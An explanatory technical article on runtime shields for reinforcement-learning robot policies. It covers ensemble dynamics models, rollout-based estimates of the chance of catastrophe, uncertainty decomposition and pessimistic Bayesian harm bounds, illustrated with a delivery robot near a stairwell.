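# Ensemble-Based Trajectory Prediction for Shielding Learned Policies from Unsafe Actions

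## What it means to shield a learned policy

Shielding is a method for keeping a machine-learned controller from doing irreversible harm while it runs. The controller, called a policy, chooses actions based on what the system observes. Engineers usually train it by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions, receives rewards, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more reward. A shield is a separate runtime component that checks each action the policy proposes and then allows, changes or replaces it. Much of the literature calls a shield a "safety filter".

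Shielding comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically. In its original form, it requires a trusted model of the surroundings. Such a model is often unavailable, so the shield must use forecasts from models learned from data. These models commonly form an ensemble, a group trained for the same prediction task with different starting weights or data samples, so their predictions can differ.

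### A robot near a stairwell

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels past an open stairwell on the upper floor of an office building. Its designers have marked falling down the stairs as a catastrophic state, meaning one the robot must never enter.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) explains the standard vocabulary with the example of a delivery drone in gusty wind, and the same terms apply to the robot with little change. The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next: the robot's position, heading and speed, and the location of the top step. An action is one command to the wheels, and this robot issues ten a second. The same command can have different results. At 1.5 metres per second the robot usually rolls 15 centimetres between commands, but occasionally a wheel slips and it slides further. The transition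 probabilities specify how likely each next state is for every state and action. The horizon, H, is the number of steps ahead that the shield considers, so H = 20 means two seconds of driving.

With F for the set of catastrophic states, the quantity the shield wants is

$$p_H(s,a)=\Pr\left(s_{t+k}\in F \text{ for some } k\in\{1,\dots,H\}\;\middle|\;s_t=s,\;a_t=a\right)$$

or, in words, the probability that some state within the next H steps is catastrophic, given the current state and the proposed action. Why stop at H? Koenighofer and colleagues point out that anything with a small chance of happening at each moment will happen eventually, given enough time. With an unlimited horizon the shield would condemn nearly everything.

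The formula fixes the first action but doesn't specify how the remaining actions are chosen. Koenighofer and colleagues assume the safest possible actions from then on, as do Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, whereas Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the policy keeps choosing. These assumptions give very different risks for a robot whose policy is about to drive it straight at the stairs. The risk is already high if the policy stays in control, but it stays low under the safest actions for as long as the robot can still brake in time. A shield that assumes the safest actions therefore steps in later and interferes less.

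Applying a risk limit to each decision separately can also allow the total risk to exceed that limit. Koenighofer and colleagues describe a small example in which the chance of disaster over four steps must stay below 10%, and in which taking a certain risky action once is acceptable but taking it repeatedly is not. A shield that considers only future risk permits the action at every step, because the policy could still behave safely afterwards. The policy can therefore take the action four times and break the limit. Most practical shields have this limitation. Keeping a running account of risks already taken would avoid it, but is harder to compute and blocks actions because of earlier risks that caused no harm.

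### One cycle of the shield

Suppose the robot is approaching the landing. The policy reads the state and proposes an action, which is to hold 1.5 metres per second and cut the corner by the stairwell. Five dynamics models, each of which predicts the next state from the current state and an action, simulate what follows. Each model produces 200 simulated sequences, called rollouts, of 20 steps each. Four of the models predict a fall in one rollout each, and the fifth predicts a fall in 16. In total, 20 of the 1,000 rollouts end in the stairwell, so the risk estimate is 2%. This is above the designers' threshold of 1%, so the shield blocks the action and the robot brakes. If the estimate had been below 1%, the shield would have sent the command to the wheels unchanged. The process repeats a tenth of a second later.

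Four of those five models each put the risk at half a percent, and any one of the four, used alone, would have let the robot through. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether the fifth model is simply bad or has learned something about that corner that the others missed.

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides a safety filter into three parts: a monitor that scores the risk, a fallback policy that takes over when the shield blocks an action, and a rule for when the takeover happens. The rule is easy to overlook, but without it the monitor can only raise an alarm. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) observes that an alarm cannot stop anything unless some component has the authority to intervene.

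Some designers do not give learned forecasts that authority. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, generate 8 or 16 candidate action sequences, forecast each one up to two seconds ahead, and score the forecasts for collision risk and progress. A fixed geometric check then deletes every candidate that breaks the robot's known limits. The learned scores can reorder the remaining candidates but cannot restore a deleted one. In simulation, the full system succeeded 7 percentage points more often than the fixed check alone, and the share of collisions that the forecasts missed fell from 21% to 14%. The remaining misses are a reasonable argument for keeping the fixed check, although it only helps against hazards included in its geometry.

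Once a shield has rejected an action, it can override it in four ways:

- Choose another action, from among those it rates as safe.
- Change the action as little as possible, so that the robot takes the same corner 30 centimetres wider.
- Hand over to a fallback policy, such as one that brakes and backs away.
- Stop and ask a person.

Researchers disagree about how a shield should respond to an unsafe action, and the best choice probably depends on the machine. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) favours the smallest change, because a policy built purely for safety ignores the task, and switching to it and back makes a robot jitter. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared the options on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, and found that plain replacement, the simplest to build, did best on average. It also tested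 a variant that limits the policy to safe actions before it chooses. When no candidate passes the safety check, Zhong and colleagues have the robot stop, then retrace its last few movements, then look for a new plan, and call a human operator only as a last resort.

### Why penalties in training are not enough

One could object that a shield is unnecessary because the robot could learn to stay clear of the stairs if it lost points for every fall during training.

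Penalties help, and most research on safe reinforcement learning uses them in some form. Usually, reward and the cost of violations are tracked separately, and the policy is trained to maximize reward while keeping the expected cost per episode within a budget. Because the budget limits only the average, individual episodes can far exceed it. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example with a budget of 25, in which a policy runs 100 episodes, 90 with no cost and 10 with a cost of 100 each. The average cost is 10, which is within budget, but one episode in ten has a cost four times the budget. That may be acceptable if the cost represents scuffed skirting boards, but not if it represents a fall down the stairs, since the safe episodes do nothing to reduce the harm.

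They then measured policies trained with five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks. In the worst 10% of episodes, the average cost was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of the policies also exceeded the budget on average across all episodes, so these figures don't only reflect rare bad episodes. The clearest example of a policy that met the budget on average but not in its worst episodes came from one algorithm on one task. Its average cost was 19 overall and 139 in the worst tenth of episodes. That policy was also nearly useless at the task, with a return of 2.9, compared with about 25 for three of the others. On the navigation tasks, tightening the constraints ruined performance before it brought the worst episodes within budget. On simulated running tasks, tighter training did bring them within budget.

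Training with penalties shapes a policy's behaviour across many situations, but it doesn't check each command before it reaches the wheels. Koenighofer and colleagues note that even a fully trained policy, acting on its best knowledge, is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions. Krasowski and colleagues give reasons to expect that it will sometimes choose one: the designers may have left something out of the penalty, and trained policies cope badly with states unlike those in training. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, warns against confusing penalty methods with a hard safety filter. The two combine well, though. In the experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, policies trained better when they were penalised each time the safety check intervened.

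### Two ways of not knowing

The robot's forecasts can be uncertain for two reasons, which call for different remedies. If the cleaners put down a new floor polish overnight, the robot's models have no good basis for predicting how far it will slide, because it has never driven on that polish. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge, and a morning of driving on the polish would reduce it. If a wheel still slips at random once every few hundred turns on a familiar floor, the uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning it comes from randomness in the process itself. More data would improve the estimate of how often the wheel slips, but wouldn't make it possible to predict whether it will slip on a particular turn.

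A single risk estimate does not distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Brorholt and colleagues use intervals to keep the two separate. With limited data, the chance that an action leads to an unsafe state might lie anywhere between 10% and 30%. If the application tolerates a 20% risk, a cautious shield uses the upper bound and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower bound and allows it. The width of the interval reflects epistemic uncertainty and shrinks with more observations. The risk that remains is aleatoric. However, a cautious shield that blocks everything unfamiliar also prevents the robot from gathering the data needed to narrow the interval.

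All of this assumes that the models signal when their predictions are unreliable, which they may not do. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a robot whose internal representation of the scene has lost track of a hidden obstacle. The model predicts a clear path, the planner takes it, and by the time the obstacle reappears the robot may have no room to stop. *ELLIPSE* (2026) gives a real example from learned navigation on staircases, where small errors can add up and carry the robot into positions its training demonstrations barely covered, leaving the policy "wrong yet confident".

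### The point of no return

A point of no return is a state that is not yet catastrophic but from which no action can avoid catastrophe. For example, a robot may still be upright and undamaged on the landing but moving too fast and too close to the edge for any command to save it. In control engineering, as *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) explains, the failure set contains the states in which failure has already happened, and the backward reachable tube contains those from which it has become inevitable. Koenighofer and colleagues use a stricter label, "dangerous", for any state from which bad luck could cause a failure whatever the agent does.

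For a moving robot, the point of no return depends mostly on braking distance. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) gives the typical case of a robot past that point, in which the braking distance exceeds the distance left to the obstacle. Braking distance is roughly v²/(2μg), where v is speed, μ is the grip of the floor and g is gravity. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot needs 23 centimetres to stop on dry carpet, with μ around 0.5, and 1.15 metres on wet tile, with μ around 0.1. The change of floor alone moves the point of no return almost a metre further back from the stairs, and the models may not account for that change.

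This puts a lower limit on the horizon. Suppose H is 5, or half a second, and the robot is one metre from the edge on wet tile, heading straight for it. It covers 75 centimetres in that time. Every rollout ends with the robot still on the landing, so the estimated risk is zero, even though the robot can no longer stop before the edge. Goodall and Belardinelli illustrate the same problem with a robot that looks two squares ahead. It steers around one vat of acid, then steps onto a conveyor belt that ends in another. A longer horizon would have included the second vat, but learned models make small errors at each step, and these accumulate over a long rollout.

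### What should a block rest on?

When engineers know the transition probabilities, they can compute the risk of an action and need only decide how much risk to accept. When the dynamics must be learned, the computed risk may be wrong. Koenighofer and colleagues warn that if the model wrongly treats a state as harmless, the shield will not keep the system out of it. This raises the question of what a decision to block an action should be based on when the dynamics are learned.

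Researchers have proposed four ways to decide when a shield should block an action. Goodall and Belardinelli simulate the policy inside a learned model and block an action when too many of the simulated futures are unsafe. Others treat the models' uncertainty as a danger in itself, much as the cautious shield of Brorholt and colleagues does, and block an action when they cannot predict its outcome with enough confidence. A third group predicts failure directly with a safety critic, a model trained to estimate the future cost of violations. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) describes the critic as vetoing any action whose estimated risk passes a threshold. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews filters that require a way to recover. They let the robot continue towards the stairs, for example, only while a known fallback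 manoeuvre could still bring it to a safe stop.

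## How an ensemble estimates the probability of catastrophe

To estimate the probability of a fall, a shield needs dynamics models that predict a range of next states. A model that returned only its best guess would predict that the robot either stays on the landing or falls down the stairs, so the estimated risk would always be 0 or 1. Engineers usually solve this with a probabilistic ensemble, a group of neural networks that each predict a spread of outcomes and differ from one another. The spread within each network represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the differences between networks represent epistemic uncertainty.

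### Training the members

Each network takes the current state and action and outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for every quantity in the next state. Each pair defines a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. For the delivery robot, a network might predict that the next command will move it 15 centimetres forward, with a standard deviation σ of 1 centimetre.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, described this design for prediction problems in general because they wanted networks whose confidence matched their accuracy. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, then used it to predict how simulated robots move, so that the robots could learn from little experience. On a simulated running robot, their system, PETS,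 needed 8 times less data than one leading method and 125 times less than another. Neither group was trying to shield a policy from unsafe actions.

Training adjusts the network's weights θ to minimise the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which is large when the recorded outcomes were improbable under the network's predictions. For one predicted quantity, leaving out a constant, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{n}\left[\frac{\left(y_n-\mu_\theta(x_n)\right)^2}{2\,\sigma_\theta^2(x_n)}+\frac{\log \sigma_\theta^2(x_n)}{2}\right]$$

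where x_n is a recorded state and action and y_n is what happened next. The left-hand term penalises errors, but penalises them less when the network has predicted a large variance. The right-hand term penalises large variances, so the network can't escape blame by always predicting one. Suppose a prediction is wrong by 3 centimetres. The loss is 4.5 if the network predicted a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, 1.6 if it predicted 3, and 2.3 if it predicted 10. The loss is lowest when the predicted spread matches the actual size of the errors, and that is how the network learns how random the robot's movement is.

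Five identical networks would be no better than one, so they have to differ. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained every network on all the data, but varied the random starting weights and the order of the data. They also tried bootstrap sampling, which gives each network its own random sample of the data, with some records appearing several times and others not at all. Each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct records, and bootstrapping made their results worse. Chua and colleagues still used bootstrap samples, also with five networks. Later work is also divided. *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gave each network 80% of the data, whereas *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2023) varied only the starting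 weights.

The loss doesn't control the variance that a network predicts for states unlike its training data. Chua and colleagues found that this variance sometimes collapsed to zero and sometimes exploded, so they kept it between the lowest and highest values that occurred on the training data. A network limited in this way can't predict more randomness on a new floor polish than it did on the least predictable familiar floor, so any further warning about the polish has to come from disagreement between the networks.

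### Simulating the next two seconds

Chua and colleagues turn these one-step predictions into rollouts by trajectory sampling, which works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the current state. Each copy, or particle, will become one rollout.
2. Assign each particle to a member of the ensemble.
3. Give that member the particle's state and the action. The member outputs a bell curve, and the computer draws the particle's next state from it at random.
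4. Continue from the new state with the next action, until the rollout reaches the horizon.

*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) applies the same procedure to tasks where mistakes are dangerous. These tasks need more particles. Chua and colleagues used 20, which was enough to compare the average reward of different actions. But if an action has a 2% chance of causing a fall, a set of 20 rollouts will contain no falls about two thirds of the time.

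Averaging the members' predictions at each time step and carrying only the average forward would take less computation, but it can hide a catastrophe from the shield. Suppose four members predict that the robot will stop 40 centimetres short of the top step, and the fifth predicts that it will end up 60 centimetres beyond it. The average is a safe stop 20 centimetres short, which none of the members predicted. Chua and colleagues tested averaging as a baseline and warn that small errors build up with no sign that anything is wrong.

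Engineers also have to decide whether a particle stays with one member for the whole rollout or moves to a randomly chosen member at every step. Suppose the members have learned different values for the grip of the floor, so that their predictions for each tenth of a second have a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. If each rollout keeps its member, the differences accumulate in the same direction, and the standard deviation reaches 20 centimetres after 20 steps. If the member changes at every step, the differences mostly cancel, and the standard deviation is only about 4.5 centimetres. Changing members simulates an unrealistic floor, whose grip can change every tenth of a second, and it can miss a fall that happens only if the floor is slippery all the way to the stairs.

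Chua and colleagues argue for keeping one member per rollout on the same grounds: they assume that the true dynamics, though unknown, stay the same over time. Keeping one member also separates aleatoric uncertainty, which is the variance among rollouts from the same member, from epistemic uncertainty, which is the variance between the members' averages. In their experiments the choice made little difference to reward, although a test of average reward could easily overlook a few missed catastrophes. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) also keep one member per rollout, because they treat each member as a separate hypothesis about the world.

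Besides hiding a lasting danger, changing members can add jitter that the real robot would never experience. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this on a toy problem in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Each change adds the models' errors to the rollout as if they were random events in the world, and the next prediction starts from a state that the error has already shifted. The simulated states soon spread more widely than the real ones.

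Their alternative, Infoprop, combines the members into one estimate of the real distribution, samples from that, and tracks how much information is lost to the models' errors. It ends the rollout when the loss becomes too large. Ni and colleagues similarly end a rollout when the members disagree more than they did anywhere in the training data. Both groups use rollouts to train policies, so they can discard the part they don't trust. A shield can't do this, because a rollout that ends after half a second when the models become unreliable doesn't show whether the robot would have fallen later. Counting that rollout as safe would make the risk estimate lowest where the models are least reliable.

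### Counting the falls

A risk model then labels the predicted states. For the stairwell it can be a simple rule: a state is catastrophic if the robot's position is past the top step. Often no one can write such a rule. Liu and colleagues studied simulated robots that receive a signal only once they have entered a hazard or touched an obstacle. They trained a classifier on past states to predict when that signal would appear, and applied it to the states in the rollouts. All members of their ensemble share this classifier. If it misses a hazard, every member's rollouts through that hazard count as safe, and the members' disagreement does not reveal the mistake.

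With labels in place, the probability is a matter of counting. For B members with N rollouts each, the risk according to member b, and the average over all members, are

$$\hat p_b=\frac{\text{rollouts of member } b \text{ that enter } F}{N},\qquad \hat p=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\hat p_b$$

where F is the set of catastrophic states. A rollout counts once if any of its states is catastrophic. Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, use a quicker method. At each future moment they fit a single bell curve to all the particles, calculate how much of it lies in the forbidden region, and compare that figure with a limit. The calculation is fast, but it has two drawbacks for a shield. Twenty moments with a 1% risk each can add up to a 20% risk over the whole horizon, and every one of them would pass a 2% limit. A single bell curve also fits badly when the members disagree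 sharply. In the earlier example, with four members stopping 40 centimetres short and one ending 60 centimetres past the edge, the fitted curve puts 31% of the probability beyond the edge, although only one member in five predicts a fall.

Now suppose the robot approaches the landing again, with five members and 100 rollouts from each. The members predict 1, 2, 2, 3 and 42 falls, which is 50 falls in 500 rollouts, or a mean risk of 10%. The designers have set the threshold at 15%, which is far too high for a real stairwell but keeps the numbers easy to follow. A shield that uses the mean allows the action, while one that uses the highest estimate, 42%, blocks it.

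With only 100 rollouts per member, chance could easily explain the gap between 1 fall and 3 falls, but not the gap between 3 and 42. The fifth member has learned different dynamics from the others, and more rollouts would only confirm this.

Splitting the variance shows how much of the uncertainty comes from this disagreement. Each rollout scores 1 if the robot falls and 0 if it doesn't, so the variance across all 500 rollouts is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. This is the sum of the average variance within members and the variance between their estimates, which is the part due to disagreement.

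| Member | Estimated risk p | Variance within the member, p(1 − p) | Squared distance from the mean, (p − 0.10)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0081 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.0196 | 0.0064 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.0196 | 0.0064 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.0291 | 0.0049 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.2436 | 0.1024 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.0644 | 0.0256 |

The variance within members, 0.0644, is the aleatoric part, and the variance between them, 0.0256, is the epistemic part. If all five members had predicted ten falls, the mean would still be 10% and the total variance 0.09, but all of that variance would be aleatoric. The mean and total variance can therefore be the same whether all five members predict a moderate risk or four predict almost no risk and one predicts a high one.

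The aleatoric figure of 0.0644 is also unreliable, because about three quarters of it comes from the fifth member. If that member is a bad model, most of the supposed randomness doesn't exist, but if it is right, the true randomness is nearly four times the average.

### The mean or the worst member

There is a good argument for using the mean. If one of the five members were correct, and each were equally likely to be that one, the probability of a fall would be 10%. Designers who wanted more caution could lower the threshold without distorting the estimate. The argument's weak point is the assumption that the members are equally likely to be correct. Each has a weight of one fifth because the engineers trained five networks, and nobody has compared the members' credibility.

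Liu and colleagues' planner generates hundreds of candidate action sequences and simulates each with every member of the ensemble. It averages the members' predicted rewards, but at each step it uses the worst violation that any member predicts. It discards the candidates that break the constraints and chooses among the rest by reward. If they all break the constraints, it favours those with the least predicted violation. Liu and colleagues call this the robust cross-entropy method, after the search procedure it modifies.

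On four simulated navigation tasks, the robust planner broke the constraints 16, 231, 7 and 96 times in the first 10,000 training steps, compared with 184, 746, 104 and 578 times for a planner that used the ordinary cross-entropy method. The robust planner earned slightly less reward. The worst-member rule may not account for the whole reduction in violations, because the planners also scored candidates differently. The ordinary planner combined reward and violations into a single score, so a high enough reward could outweigh a violation, whereas the robust planner removed unsafe candidates before it compared rewards.

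The worst-member rule can also become more cautious as the ensemble grows, because adding a member can raise the highest estimate but never lower it. Suppose each network has a 2% chance of training badly and predicting falls where there are none. An ensemble of five has about a 10% chance of containing such a network, and an ensemble of 100 has an 87% chance. Adding networks would then make the robot stop unnecessarily more often. The mean generally gets better with more members.

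Ni and colleagues argue for averaging and against pessimism with the example of a two-armed slot machine. The training data cover only one arm, which pays out half the time. An agent penalized heavily enough for uncertainty always pulls the familiar arm. An agent trained on the average over many plausible models tries the unfamiliar arm a few times and then settles on the better one. Its potential gain from finding a better arm is much larger than its loss from trying a worse one. I find it hard to apply this argument to shields, though, because it relies on mistakes doing little harm.

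 A robot that tries an unfamiliar route past the stairwell may get only one attempt.

### The most pessimistic theory that is still plausible

A rule between these two would use the fifth member's prediction only if the evidence gave that member some support. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) develop such a rule and prove a guarantee for it in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They imagine a committee of wise people with different theories of the world. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if the right member is in the minority. Following whoever predicts the most harm is always safe, but it gives a far-fetched theory as much influence as a well-supported one. They therefore consider only the theories that remain plausible and use the most pessimistic of those.

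The rule measures plausibility by Bayesian inference. A theory's posterior weight given the data D is proportional to its prior weight times the probability it assigned to D. The rule ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The shield then blocks an action if any theory kept puts the probability of harm above the threshold.

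Suppose the robot's driving logs fit the fifth member poorly, so that its weight falls to 1% and the other four share the rest equally. With α = 0.05, the rule drops the fifth member. The highest remaining estimate is 3%, so the robot may proceed. With α = 0.005, the rule keeps the fifth member, and the shield blocks the action because that member's estimate is 42%.

The guarantee concerns the true theory, τ*. Let H = 1 mean that harm occurs, let x be the situation and proposed action, and let K be the set of theories that the rule keeps. If α is smaller than δ times the prior weight of τ*, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

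$$\Pr(H=1\mid x,\tau^*,D)\;\le\;\max_{\tau\in K}\Pr(H=1\mid x,\tau,D)$$

at every moment and for every action. In words, the true risk is never higher than the most pessimistic plausible estimate.

The proof uses the fact that, with probability at most δ, the true theory's posterior weight ever falls below δ times its prior weight, however much data arrives. The weights sum to 1, so any theory whose weight stays above α is included in K. The true theory therefore stays in K with probability at least 1 − δ, and in that case the maximum over K is at least the true theory's estimate.

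The guarantee requires the true theory to have a prior weight above zero, because no amount of data can raise a weight of zero. A small prior weight is enough, but it makes the rule very cautious. If the true theory starts with a weight of 1 in 1,000 and the designers want the guarantee to hold with 95% probability, α must be below 0.00005. The shield must then account for theories with as little as 1/20,000 of the total weight, and some of those will predict harm from almost any action.

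Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations from a fixed source. With enough data, the shield can use the single theory whose posterior weight times predicted harm is highest. They don't specify how much data is enough, and a robot's observations aren't independent, since each position depends on the last.

The test of the rules used a ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a payout exceeds a limit. The agent seeks high payouts, which raises the risk of an explosion. A hidden string of ten binary digits determines the average payout of each arm, so there are 1,024 possible theories, and the agent updates their weights after every pull. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls and ends early if the shield rejects every arm. The comparison covered 10,000 episodes and included a shield that averages over the theories by posterior weight and one that is given the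 true theory, which the other shields lack.

With α near zero, the pessimistic rule rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died and earned little. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and the agent died often. At intermediate values, it performed much like the average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse. For actions with a true 50% chance of an explosion, large values of α usually made the estimate too low. Even the cheating shield had many deaths when it allowed a 10% risk per pull, because 25 pulls at that risk end in an explosion 93% of the time.

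The added complexity seems to bring little benefit in this experiment, whose setup favours averaging. The computer chose each hidden string at random from the same 1,024 strings that the agent initially considered equally likely. The agent's prior was therefore exactly right, so the average was the correct probability of harm given the agent's observations. Pessimism should be more useful when the prior is wrong, but the experiment didn't test this.

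The rule has one advantage over averaging. Suppose one theory defines harm as the robot falling, and an otherwise identical theory defines it as the fall sensor recording a fall. While the sensor works, both predict the same data, so we can't tell from the data which is correct. Bengio and colleagues show that, with a small enough α, the rule very probably keeps both theories until the sensor first fails. If the first theory also counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the shield can block an action that would disable the sensor.

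### Why five networks are not a posterior

Applying the harm bound to a robot would require posterior probabilities for all the ways its dynamics might work. For neural networks, that means a distribution over all possible settings of the weights. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) describes Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws samples from that distribution, as the gold standard, but one that takes too much computation to be practical. An ensemble replaces the distribution with a few points. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) describes an ensemble as a set of equal spikes, each at a setting of the weights that fits the data better than nearby settings do. *Uncertainty Quantification in Scientific Machine Learning* (2022) notes that these points are peaks of the posterior, not random samples from it. The number of networks at a peak therefore doesn't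 show how much probability lies around it.

*The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) is more favourable to ensembles. It argues that accurate average predictions don't require faithful samples from the posterior, and that a few networks that fit the data in different ways can produce a better average than many samples from around one peak. This is a reasonable defence of ensembles as predictors, but a shield must also account for unlikely theories that predict disaster. Five equally weighted networks can't give a theory a 5% probability. Even if training did draw networks at random from the posterior, five draws would miss such a theory 77% of the time, and otherwise would give it a weight of at least 20%, which is at least four times too high.

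Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, prove that, under idealised assumptions, an ensemble performs exact Bayesian averaging with a prior that is learned from the data and puts all its weight on the trained networks. Under that prior, the harm bound applies only if one of the five networks is exactly right, which is unrealistic for a robot on a polished floor. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also point out that even exact Bayesian averaging may fail when conditions differ from those in the training data.

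More members help. Ni and colleagues use 100 because they consider five inadequate for long rollouts, in which errors in the approximate posterior grow with each step. On 12 simulated movement tasks, their average score was 80.1 with 100 members, 71.6 with 20 and 65.9 with five. These scores measure reward, not safety, but they suggest that five networks leave out plausible dynamics that matter. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *World Models* that the computation grows in proportion to the number of members, which is a serious obstacle for models with billions of parameters. Even for the small networks in the delivery robot, 100 members with 100 rollouts of 20 steps each would require 200,000 predictions every tenth of a second.

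## The case for simulating the policy and counting unsafe futures

Engineers building a shield for the delivery robot may have no equations for how its wheels grip the floor, but they can tell afterward whether the robot fell down the stairs. With Goodall and Belardinelli's shield, people only have to label states as safe or unsafe. The shield learns the dynamics from recorded experience, simulates the policy inside the learned model, and counts the simulated futures that contain a violation.

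The result is a probability, which an operator can compare with a limit agreed in advance. A building manager can understand a 2% chance of a fall in the next two seconds, but not a safety score of 0.7. Because the rollouts follow the policy, the shield uses its computing time on what the robot is likely to do. When the shield blocks an action, engineers can replay the simulated futures that caused the block. In *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, He, León and Belardinelli (2021) claim this as an advantage over methods with no model.

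### From an emulator to a learned model

The first version of this idea used an exact simulator. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) wrote 43 safety rules for Atari video games, such as not letting a gun overheat, and tested leading game-playing agents against them. There were 24 rules that every agent broke and only four that every agent kept.

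Their remedy, bounded prescience shielding, runs the game's own emulator forward from the current state and forbids any action that can't be followed by a safe sequence of H steps. Atari games have up to 18 actions, so a full search five steps deep could cover almost 1.9 million sequences. The shield usually avoids this by trying the agent's preferred actions first and searching others only if those lead to a violation. With H = 5, it stopped both tested agents from breaking the "shallow" rules, those for which a safe strategy still existed at most 10 frames before the violation. It couldn't help with a rule against missing every pin in Bowling, because the bad throw comes hundreds of frames before the miss.

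No one has an exact emulator of an office building, so He et al. replaced the emulator with a world model, which learns to compress images into latent states and predict how those states change. They added a classifier that labels latent states as safe or unsafe. Their method, latent shielding, simulates the proposed action in the world model, then lets the policy choose the later actions, with a little random noise. It repeats this several times and blocks the action if too many rollouts become unsafe. In one task, a car had to stop close to a cliff edge. The shield ran 10 rollouts with a threshold of 15%, so two unsafe rollouts were enough to block an action. After blocking an action, it tried others until one passed, and picked one at random if none did.

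The look-ahead was only 2 steps in a grid world and 6 steps at the cliff. Goodall and Belardinelli later gave latent shielding a horizon of 15, but that was the length of the rollouts used to train its policy.

Over five training runs in a fixed grid world, the shield cut violations from 2.25 to 0.30 per test episode. In randomly generated grids, it cut them from 33.7 to 4.5. A shield that used the true simulator allowed none in either case. Violations during training in the generated grids fell only from 15,309 to 14,018, partly because the model has to encounter unsafe states before it can recognise them. These violations are a necessary sacrifice, according to He and colleagues, unless the model can be trained beforehand. A robot learning near a real stairwell would need that pre-training.

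They also found that a learned shield can hinder its own improvement. A new model may label every state unsafe, which stops the agent from exploring and collecting the data that would correct the labels. They therefore left the shield off at first and phased it in as the model improved.

### Approximate model-based shielding, line by line

Goodall and Belardinelli developed latent shielding into approximate model-based shielding, or AMBS. It uses DreamerV3, which learns a world model from images and trains a policy inside it. AMBS adds a cost predictor, whose target is 0 for a safe state and 10 for a violation. It also trains a fallback policy that ignores reward and minimises cost. Two safety critics estimate the future cost of leaving the original policy in control.

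For each proposed action, the shield does the following:

1. It starts the world model from the current latent state and plays the proposed action.
2. It lets the policy choose further actions until the rollout is H = 15 steps long.
3. It predicts the cost of each step and adds the critics' estimate of what comes afterwards.
4. It marks the rollout as safe if the total cost is below a limit.
5. It repeats this for m = 512 rollouts and calculates the fraction that were safe.
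6. It allows the action if that fraction is high enough, and otherwise takes an action from the fallback policy.

The cost of a rollout τ in step 3, and the test in step 4, are

$$\text{cost}(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{H-1}\gamma^{\,t-1}\hat c_t+\min\{v_1(\hat s_H),v_2(\hat s_H)\},\qquad \text{cost}(\tau)<\gamma^{\,T-1}C$$

where ĉ is a predicted cost, v₁ and v₂ are the critics, ŝ_H is the last simulated state, C = 10 is the cost of a violation and T = 30 is the full look-ahead. The discount factor γ makes later costs count slightly less. At γ = 0.997, a violation at step 30 costs 9.17 and one at step 31 costs 9.14. The limit is 9.17, so if the predictions are right, a rollout below it has no violation in the first 30 steps.

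The method uses critics because model errors build up over a long rollout. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023), which presents an earlier version of the method, illustrates the benefit with the robot whose conveyor belt ends in acid. A critic can learn that standing on the belt is unsafe, so the shield can keep the robot off it without simulating the whole ride.

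This works well for a belt that always ends in acid, but less well for moderate risks. Suppose a rollout reaches step 15 in a state from which the policy would soon crash half the time. An accurate critic would value that state at about 5, well below the 9.17 threshold, so the rollout would count as safe. If all 512 rollouts ended in such states, the shield would estimate the risk as zero when it was about 50%. Simulating all 30 steps would have shown a crash in about half the rollouts. The critics therefore extend the look-ahead mainly for violations that are nearly certain.

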